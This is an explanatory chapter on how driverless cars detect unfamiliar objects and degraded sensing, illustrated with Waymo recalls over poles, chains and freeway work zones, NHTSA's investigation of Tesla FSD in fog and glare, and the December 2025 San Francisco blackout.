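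NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 28 January 2026. It will also examine how the car is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits and how it responded after the impact. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it issued its preliminary report on 3 March.

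## Recognising objects and scenes that the training data lacked

The modules described so far rely on lists that engineers drew up in advance: object classes for detectors, faults for position bounds, and ways in which vehicles move for predictors. The road also contains things on none of these lists, such as a horse-drawn carriage or a sofa that has fallen off a van. Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the training data, so that the car can slow down, ask for help or at least record the scene for later labelling.

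Methods for detecting unfamiliar objects do much better than chance on test images, but such objects are so rare on the road that most alarms would be false. The methods would probably also have helped little in several documented failures, in which driverless cars mishandled familiar objects such as poles and cones.

### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Many classifiers turn their logits into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

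p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over the classes on the list. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 whatever the image shows. Suppose a network with five possible labels has to classify the horse-drawn carriage. If the logit is 4 for "truck" and −1 for each of the others, the network assigns "truck" a probability of 97%.

An ordinary truck might produce a logit of 10 for "truck" and 5 for each of the others, which also gives 97%. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so it discards their overall level, which separates the truck from the carriage in this example.

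Other detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low. But the software then deletes the box and treats the carriage as background. An "other" class helps only with the kinds of object that engineers put into it during training, and the later modules must still be designed to handle it. Uber's software had such a class, and in the Tempe crash it treated objects labelled "other" as static.

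### What each method can and cannot notice

The simplest method flags an object when its highest class probability is low. It would miss the carriage at 97%. The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = T ln Σ e^(z_k / T)

With the temperature T set to 1, the truck scores 10.0 and the carriage 4.0, so a threshold of 7 would separate them. The network has already computed the logits, so computing the score takes almost no extra time. But the score works only if unfamiliar objects produce weak logits, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

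Engineers can also look one step earlier. Before it computes the logits, a network turns each part of the image into a vector of numbers, called features. Objects of one class tend to form a cluster, and the software can measure how far a new vector h lies from the cluster's centre μ:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the cluster's covariance. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which extends the consistency check for satellite fixes to many dimensions. It can flag a carriage whose logits look like a truck's. It may also flag an ordinary truck in strange light, because light changes the features. If the network never learned features that distinguish carriages from trucks, the carriage's features will fall inside the truck cluster, and no distance measure will be able to flag it.

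Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, measure direction instead of distance. They find the directions along which the features of familiar pixels vary most, then calculate how much of a new vector's length lies along them:

r = |P(h − μ)| / |h − μ|

P is the projection onto those main directions. Suppose there is only one main direction, and a new vector extends 3 units along it and 4 units across it. The projection's length is 3 and the vector's is 5, so the ratio is 0.6, which suggests something unfamiliar. But a vector that extends half a unit along the main direction and nothing across it has a ratio of 1, so it looks perfectly familiar even if it came from a blank panel of a kind absent from the training data. In the team's earlier work on image classification, scores of this type missed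 simple anomalies close to the main directions. The researchers therefore combine the ratio with the energy score, which may detect the blank panel if it produces unusual logits.

Reconstruction methods train a second network to compress and redraw familiar images. The software then compares each image with its redrawn copy and flags the parts that differ. This can reveal a sofa that the network has never learned to draw. However, a network that redraws general textures well may also reproduce a plain grey box on grey asphalt, so the software misses the box. Ordinary leaves and gravel may come out blurred and cause many false alarms.

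Class-free detection estimates whether something solid occupies each part of the space around the car, without classifying the object. Stanley's rule about 15-centimetre steps was an early example, and newer systems train a network to estimate the probability that each small block of space is occupied. This is probably the most useful safeguard against a fallen sofa, because the car can avoid the sofa without recognising it. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the car had stopped classifying the pedestrian but still braked for the occupied space, although too late.

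Thin objects are harder to detect. Rows of lidar beams spaced 0.2° apart are 7 centimetres apart at a range of 20 metres, so they have only about a one-in-seven chance of hitting a taut, horizontal chain 1 centimetre thick, ignoring the beams' width. Occupancy also doesn't capture what objects mean. A plastic bag and a lump of concrete can fill the same block, and the gap between two traffic cones counts as empty space even when the cones mark a closed lane.

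Vision-language models could in principle recognise that a row of cones closes a lane, because they are trained on images and text that cover far more than a driving dataset does. Software can compare part of an image with phrases such as "a horse-drawn carriage", or have the model describe the scene. But the first method still chooses from a list, though a longer one, and the second can produce a fluent description that is wrong. These models are also slow, so a car may query them only when its own software reports uncertainty, as in the simulator study by Chen and colleagues.

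All these methods assume that strange inputs occur by chance, but someone who deliberately deceives a sensor chooses an input that the noise model treats as almost impossible. Random noise that is equally likely to brighten or darken each of 100 independent pixels will brighten all of them about once in 10³⁰ frames, but an adversary can do it every time. Error rates from ordinary driving therefore don't apply to deliberate deception, and the adversary may pick an input that the anomaly detector also fails to flag. Sensors that work on different physical principles make deception harder, because the adversary has to fool them all consistently.

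### How benchmarks score anomaly detectors

Much of the research uses semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, and gives each pixel a separate score for how unfamiliar it is. Fishyscapes is an established benchmark for this task on driving images. Zhang and colleagues note that SegmentMeIfYouCan evaluates results for both pixels and connected regions.

A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pixel gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar pixels.

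AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how rare unfamiliar pixels are. Suppose an image has 256 by 512 pixels, an unfamiliar object covers 200 of them, and FPR95 is 5%. At the threshold that catches 95% of the object's pixels, the detector flags 190 pixels on the object and about 6,540 elsewhere. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to the object, is therefore only about 3%. Average precision, which averages precision over many thresholds, would reveal this problem.

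Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. If an image contains a carriage of 10,000 pixels and a box of 100, a detector that finds the whole carriage but misses the box detects 99% of the unfamiliar pixels but only half of the objects. Scoring connected regions corrects for this. The correction matters because a distant obstacle covers few pixels while the car can still stop comfortably.

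Zhang and colleagues tested their score on miniMUAD, a small subset of a driving dataset. They trained a network on 19 classes and treated pixels from any other class as unfamiliar. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the direction ratio alone, 0.817 for the energy score alone and 0.812 for an ensemble. It requires only one run of one network, so it takes much less computation than the ensemble.

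Even so, the combined score ranks a familiar pixel above an unfamiliar one in about 15% of pairs. The ensemble also did better at the most sensitive settings, where the detector must catch nearly all unfamiliar pixels. Those settings suit a car that must detect rare obstacles, so engineers who rank methods by AUROC could choose the wrong one. The researchers picked the subset partly to limit the influence of extreme light and weather, so the results don't show whether the score can distinguish fog or glare from a strange object.

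### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Among 10,000 frames, it flags the unfamiliar one with a probability of 0.95, and it flags about 500 of the 9,999 familiar ones. That makes

500 / 0.95 ≈ 526

false alarms for each true one. At ten frames a second, the car would have a false alarm every two seconds. The example is also generous. A detector this good would have an AUROC of at least 0.90, higher than any in the miniMUAD test, although that test scored pixels and not frames.

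The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability that the frame is unfamiliar from 0.01% to 0.19%. Under the decision rule from the previous section, the car should respond only if ignoring an unfamiliar frame would be more than about 526 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Lifting off the accelerator on an empty road might pass that test, but emergency braking with a lorry close behind would not.

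Engineers could count an alarm only if it appears in three frames in a row. If the errors were independent, this would leave only about 1.5 false alarms for each true one. But if half of the false alarms have lasting causes, such as a mural that looks strange in every frame, about 290 remain for each true one. Ignoring alarms outside the car's path helps more. If the path contains all the dangerous objects but only 1% of the false alarms, the ratio of false to true alarms falls from 526 to about 5.

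False alarms do much less harm when people are reviewing recorded frames than when a car is driving. If a reviewer needs two seconds to dismiss a frame, finding each real anomaly takes about 18 minutes, and it can then be used in the next round of training. Companies can therefore use an anomaly detector to search their logs long before it is good enough to control the brakes.

### Collisions with a pole, chains and gates

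On the road, self-driving cars fail with unusual objects in three ways. The car may not detect the object, it may detect the object but misidentify it, or it may identify it correctly but give something else priority. Anomaly detection mainly helps with the first two.

The utility pole belongs in the second group. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path. Finally, there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

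Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The software may have been nearly certain that something was there but wrong about how much harm a collision would do, unlike in the deep-water example, where the consequences were fixed and the probability was uncertain. An anomaly detector might well not have flagged the pole, because wooden poles are common and the training data very likely contained thousands of them.

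The map condition may explain why the error had done little harm before. Where the map marked a hard edge in front of a pole, the car kept away from the pole whatever its damage score. In the alley, the map marked no such edge, so nothing offset the low score. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had the two updates by 6 June. The car now depends less on either one, because the corrected damage score protects it where the map is incomplete.

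Collisions with chains and gates are harder to place in one group. Waymo reported them in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and attributed them to how the car detected the object or how it responded to the detection, a description that covers all three groups. A chain can return too few laser points, a network can label a closed gate as a fence beside the road, and a planner can give too little weight to an obstacle detected with low confidence.

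When NHTSA questioned Waymo, it cited seven collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo released the final software update on 7 November 2024 and finished installing it on 26 December, so the last collision happened during the rollout. The filing doesn't show whether that car had the update. Waymo said the new software significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but gave no rate. It filed the recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025.

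The table adds the cases from 2026, including the flood recall.

| Case | What failed, in Waymo's account |
|---|---|
| Utility pole, 2024 | Detected, but with a low damage score |
| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Detection or response |
| Flooded lane, April 2026 | Detected, but the response was too weak |
| Freeway ramp closures, April 2026 | The software did not recognise the signs |
| Coned-off freeway lanes, May 2026 | The software did not recognise the closure, gave another hazard priority, or both |

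### Thirteen drives into freeway work zones

The cones, signs, trucks and workers in a freeway work zone all appear in ordinary driving data, so a detector that checks each object separately may find nothing unusual. But their arrangement matters, because a row of cones can close a lane that the map still shows as open.

Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The first work zone entries that Waymo later listed were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each case, the software did not recognise ramp closure signs, and the car drove past them into a planned work zone. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures.

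Advance notice of closures can keep a car away from a ramp, but it doesn't help if the notice is missing or the car reaches the cones by another route. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It said the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

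These two explanations call for different repairs. Suppose debris is in the car's lane, and staying in the lane has an expected penalty of 10. The software is 90% sure that the next lane is closed. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 100, moving over has an expected penalty of 90, so the car should stay in its lane and brake. If the engineers have set that penalty at only 5, moving over has an expected penalty of 4.5, and the car drives between the cones. A better detector would not change this decision, because even certainty that the lane was closed would raise the expected penalty only to 5. These numbers are invented. Waymo has not said how many of the seven cars had recognised the closure.

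In one such failure, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco in May when their car drove through a construction zone with police behind it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Slade said there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

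Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) dates the company's first report to 12 June. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software meant to recognise work zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a work zone. Slowing down for a work zone that isn't there does little harm, so the software can usefully do this at a low level of certainty. The old software could carry on at speed until it was sure.

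Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. According to its filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The two dates may refer to different stages of the return.

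### The same failure after the fix

Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had installed an update on 6 November intended to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the three cars on 9 November entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Waymo said that none of the eleven incidents involved a collision or an injury.

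| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's next step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Temporary freeway restriction and better notice of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Second restriction, then recall 26E035 and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Nationwide freeway halt and recall 26E086 |

The spring and autumn totals are similar, with 13 incidents in 38 days and 11 in 40, but the June fix may still have helped. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had expanded its California service area in August, so its cars may have met many more closures. Judging whether the fix helped would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which the June filing doesn't include. The fix was incomplete, though, since in the autumn cars again drove past cones into closed lanes, which it was meant to prevent.

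The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Because the cars ran much the same software, the 13 spring entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. If several cars entered the same closure, warning the fleet immediately after the first entry could have stopped the rest, even without better perception.

Two incidents led California to act. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These are probably among the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November. In the second, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked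 its way.

Unlike a row of cones, a rolling police roadblock is made up of ordinary moving vehicles, and the road beside them may be clear. The software has to recognise that the patrol cars' slow, coordinated driving is an instruction to everyone behind them. Even if its object detector works perfectly, a system that treats the patrol cars only as slow traffic will plan to overtake them.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, for both testing and service. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News reported that the DMV said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in Phoenix,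 Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, but its cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of the driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. The description again includes both recognition and response, so readers can't tell from it which one the June software left unrepaired.

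The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV has not published a numerical standard. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without a failure to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. A hundred cars passing the same cones on one night would count as far fewer than 100 independent closures. Waymo can collect some of this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a mistake becomes dangerous. According to Rivers, Waymo was still working on the remedy on 30 November, and its freeway trips remained suspended.

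## Noticing degraded sensing and falling back safely

A car that enters a fog bank has to recognize that it can no longer detect objects as far ahead. Engineers call this kind of software check during a drive runtime monitoring. A runtime monitor estimates how well the car would detect an ordinary object, whereas an anomaly detector looks for strange ones. The estimate is useful only if the car has a safe response and enough time to carry it out.

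### Checking the sensors while driving

One simple check is to look for parts of a camera image that stay the same while the car moves. A patch whose brightness hardly changes for several seconds may be mud on the lens. Clear sky hardly changes either, so the check works best on the part of the image that shows the road.

To estimate visibility in fog, software can measure how much contrast has been lost at a known distance. In even fog, the contrast of an object against the sky falls with distance d as

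C = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures how strongly the fog scatters and absorbs light. Suppose a dark sign 20 metres ahead shows 37% of its clear-air contrast. Then β is 0.05 per metre. Meteorologists commonly define daytime visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which here is 60 metres. A detector that needs 20% contrast would have a range of only 32 metres, so the car should base its speed on the detector's range and not on the meteorologist's figure. The formula doesn't cover glare, for which software can count the pixels that have turned plain white.

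A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare what they detect. Suppose its camera normally misses 10% of the vehicles that its radar detects within 100 metres, but has missed eight of the last 20. If misses are independent, a camera working normally would miss eight or more in only about one in 2,400 such samples, so the camera has probably got worse. This check works only when there is traffic to detect, and it gives no warning when both sensors fail together. Camera-only cars can't use it.

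On an empty road, a car can use mapped landmarks to check its detection range. If the map placed ten signs 60 to 100 metres ahead during the last minute, and the car detected only one at that distance instead of the usual nine, its detection range has probably fallen below 60 metres, whatever the cause. But the car can also miss signs because a lorry in front hides all ten, or because a localisation error makes it look for them in the wrong place.

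Outside weather data can warn the car before it reaches fog or a flood, but a regional forecast can miss a fog bank a few hundred metres wide. Such data suits decisions about a whole service better than decisions about speed on one stretch of road. Particle News, a news-summary site, reported that Waymo paused Bay Area rides in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service.

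Poor visibility is rare, so most of these monitors' alarms may be false, as with anomaly detectors. Slowing down slightly for a false alarm does little harm, but a driver who hears a chime each time may learn to ignore it.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a car is travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) and can detect obstacles only 60 metres ahead. A stopped lorry comes into range about 2 seconds before the car would reach it. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is

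29 × 1.5 + 29² / (2 × 6) ≈ 44 + 70 = 114 metres

The car travels 44 of the 60 metres before the brakes engage, and hits the lorry at about 57 mph. A warning at the moment of detection is therefore too late, even if it is accurate and the driver is alert. To stop in time, the car must already be travelling at about 19 m/s (43 mph) or less.

More generally, for a detection range d, a delay r and a braking rate k, the highest speed from which the car can stop is

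v = √(k²r² + 2kd) − kr

The table gives this speed in mph for braking at 6 m/s². The delay runs from the moment the obstacle comes within range.

| Delay before braking | 30 m range | 60 m range | 120 m range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, software brakes by itself | 40 | 57 | 82 |
| 1.5 s, alert driver | 27 | 43 | 67 |
| 3 s, slow warning or distracted driver | 18 | 32 | 54 |

Wet roads would lower all these speeds. The 0.2-second row also assumes that the software detects the lorry as soon as it comes within range and brakes at once.

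The driver also needs time to slow down. Slowing from 29 to 19 m/s at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about 3 seconds, plus 1.5 seconds to react, and the car covers about 120 metres in that time. Unless the fog thickens gradually, the monitor has to detect the fog bank from that distance. A monitor that measures only how badly the camera is affected now will not give a warning until the car is in the fog.

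### What each response assumes

Slowing down disrupts the trip least, but it relies on a good estimate of the detection range. It also works only if the car can still detect something, so no speed is safe if mud covers the whole front camera. In fog, drivers behind may not see far either, so a car that slows sharply risks being hit from behind.

An alert relies on the driver being ready, understanding the message and seeing better than the car. A driver with a sun visor may see well in glare that blinds a camera, but dense fog hides the road from both. At Level 2, the driver should already be watching, so the alert is an extra safeguard. A Level 3 system has to keep driving safely while the driver takes over.

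Remote staff usually look at images from the car's cameras. They can interpret a clear but puzzling scene, such as an officer waving traffic through, but they can't see through fog that the cameras can't penetrate. Remote help also requires a working connection and somebody free to answer.

Stopping is a safe fallback only if the car can reach a safe place with its remaining sensors. If it stops in its lane on a foggy motorway, it endangers the traffic behind, like the stopped lorry in the example. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pressed for four years for SAE International's standard to set a minimum requirement for a minimal risk condition. He says that if a system simply pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not, it is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

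A company that runs its own fleet can also withdraw the service, as Waymo did through weather limits after the April flood. This assumes that the company finds out about the conditions early enough, and that cars already on the road can still park or return to a depot in them.

### Nine crashes with Tesla's FSD

Tesla's FSD is supervised driver assistance, so its fallback is the human driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the car warns that driver in time.

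When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it developed software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA calls this software a degradation detection system. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. Its engineering analysis, EA26002, covers nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian and another that involved an injury.

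NHTSA found that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency did not publish how long before impact the alerts came. By the arithmetic above, a driver alerted 1.5 seconds before impact would only just be starting to brake.

The finding that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it probably doesn't cover all nine crashes. The agency's wording is ambiguous, but the finding follows a sentence about additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

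The missed vehicles and the missed warnings may have had the same cause. If glare turns part of an image white, the detector misses the car ahead, and a monitor that uses the same image has to flag the white area as possibly hiding something. If the detector reports no vehicle there, its output doesn't indicate a problem to the monitor.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal crash-reporting order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it. Tesla judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

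Tesla said the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* treats this as an admission that it would not have helped in the other six. That reading is reasonable, but the claim is weak even for the three, because an earlier alert doesn't always prevent a crash. The three-in-nine figure also doesn't measure how well the update works in general, because the nine are all crashes that the old software failed to prevent. They exclude every foggy drive on which the old software gave a warning in time. NHTSA's concern covers the updated software as well as the original.

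The count of nine may also be too low, partly because of the gaps in Tesla's data and labelling described earlier. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting also receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, so the most severe crashes may be the most likely to be missing from the data. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

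### The July 2026 request and Tesla's position

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several are about how long the software takes to recognise fog, glare or dust after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. If recognition takes 1 second, the alert another half-second and the driver's reaction 1.5 seconds, the total delay is 3 seconds, and the safe speed with a 60-metre range falls from 43 to 32 mph.

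NHTSA also asked for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitoring software. The agency could use those figures to check whether the warnings come early enough at the speeds FSD allows.

The agency's other questions suggest that false alarms may have influenced Tesla's design. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so only a driver who looks at the screen will notice it. The agency wants the reasons for the change and any safety testing. It also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased misses.

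The agency requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed.

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted in a 2025 letter that Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD does not make the car autonomous. On this view, an attentive driver will see the fog and slow down with or without an alert. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Better processing of the raw camera signal could plausibly help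 with glare, but it can help less with fog, which scatters light before it reaches the lens.

NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's other messages undermine its instructions. It listed 15 public examples, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one from Elon Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

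Driver monitoring can fail in the same conditions as the road-facing cameras. According to Tesla's manual, as cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the cabin camera's monitoring will not activate when the driver wears sunglasses. In low sun, a driver may put on sunglasses just as glare starts to impair the road-facing cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the crashes, the current alerts and "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends listed no outcome in its overview after a crash in mid-October. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency's 18-month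 target for such an analysis runs to September 2027.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo's cars have no driver to alert, so the company relies partly on remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

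Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose well above the usual volume. The cars are designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark intersections until they got one. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

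*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another car blocked firefighters at the substation fire, and a third blocked a unit on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. At a hearing in January, Waymo had described such obstructions as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

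Suspending the service did not clear the cars from the streets. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark intersections, and stalled cars still needed help.

### Why the queue for help grew

A company can staff a help desk economically if its cars need help at unrelated times. If, on average, each of 800 cars needs help once every 200 minutes, the desk receives four requests per minute. Staff who can answer ten a minute will seldom fall behind, because more than ten requests arrive in only about 0.3% of minutes.

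Now suppose a power cut makes every moving car request help once every 40 minutes. Twenty requests arrive in the first minute, twice what the staff can answer. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue's growth slows, but after half an hour about 210 cars are waiting. A car that joins then will wait 21 minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its own. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the company left out the number of requests, the response times and how many cars stalled at intersections.

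The staffing calculation fails because one condition affects all the cars at once, just as multiplying the miss rates of two sensors fails in fog that affects both. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free the cars in a particular order. He also speculates that poor systems for sorting requests could have lengthened the delays.

The power cut may have weakened the connection as well. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said that its effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In its later account to the commission, Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests. The omission matters for choosing a remedy, because more staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car that has lost its connection.

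Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The thousands of successful crossings support his view, but the cars were also programmed to wait in the road for an answer, so they blocked streets when the help desk was slow to respond.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as having a power cut so that its cars ask for help less often. Bayes' rule shows why marking a region should help. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is normally out, and a camera records 99% of dead signals as dark but also records one working signal in 1,000 as dark, perhaps because of the pulsing LEDs described earlier. When a signal looks dark, the probability that it is out is then only 9%, so it makes sense for the car to ask. If the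 region is correctly marked and half its signals are out, the probability rises to 99.9%, and cars can treat those intersections as four-way stops without making hundreds of separate requests.

But the mark has to be accurate. If it stays after the power returns, the software will still compute 99.9% when the correct figure is back to 9%, and a car could treat a red light as a stop sign. Waymo has not said how it sets a region's boundaries or when it removes the mark.

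At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a system to prioritise urgent problems. SFCTA reported that the company would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a surge in requests the help desk could now handle.

The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response, according to SFMTA. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed that remote assistance needs regulation (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness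 During Crises*, 2025). Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking.

Marking a region solves the problem of dark traffic signals, but an earthquake could block roads, cut the network and knock out signals all at once. Cars would then need a fallback that works without a reply, such as pulling over to the kerb after waiting a fixed time for one. Waymo could test this by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed course and counting how many clear the lane by themselves.

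## Estimating safety from miles driven and crashes

Researchers estimate how often self-driving cars crash by dividing a fleet's crashes by its mileage, then compare the result with the rate for human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact hub, where the company publishes its crash data. Over that distance they were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human rate.

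That gap is too large to be due to chance, and outside researchers have also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, new software and perception in rare conditions.

### Matching roads, crashes and reports

A fleet that works mainly in dense districts will crash more often per mile than one in the suburbs, even if both drive equally well. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their city average is then 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with the 5.2 that human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. A fleet with a rate of 3 would be slightly above the city average but 42% below that benchmark.

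To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes human crashes from police records for the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each district by its share of Waymo's mileage. The adjusted human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national benchmark would be misleading.

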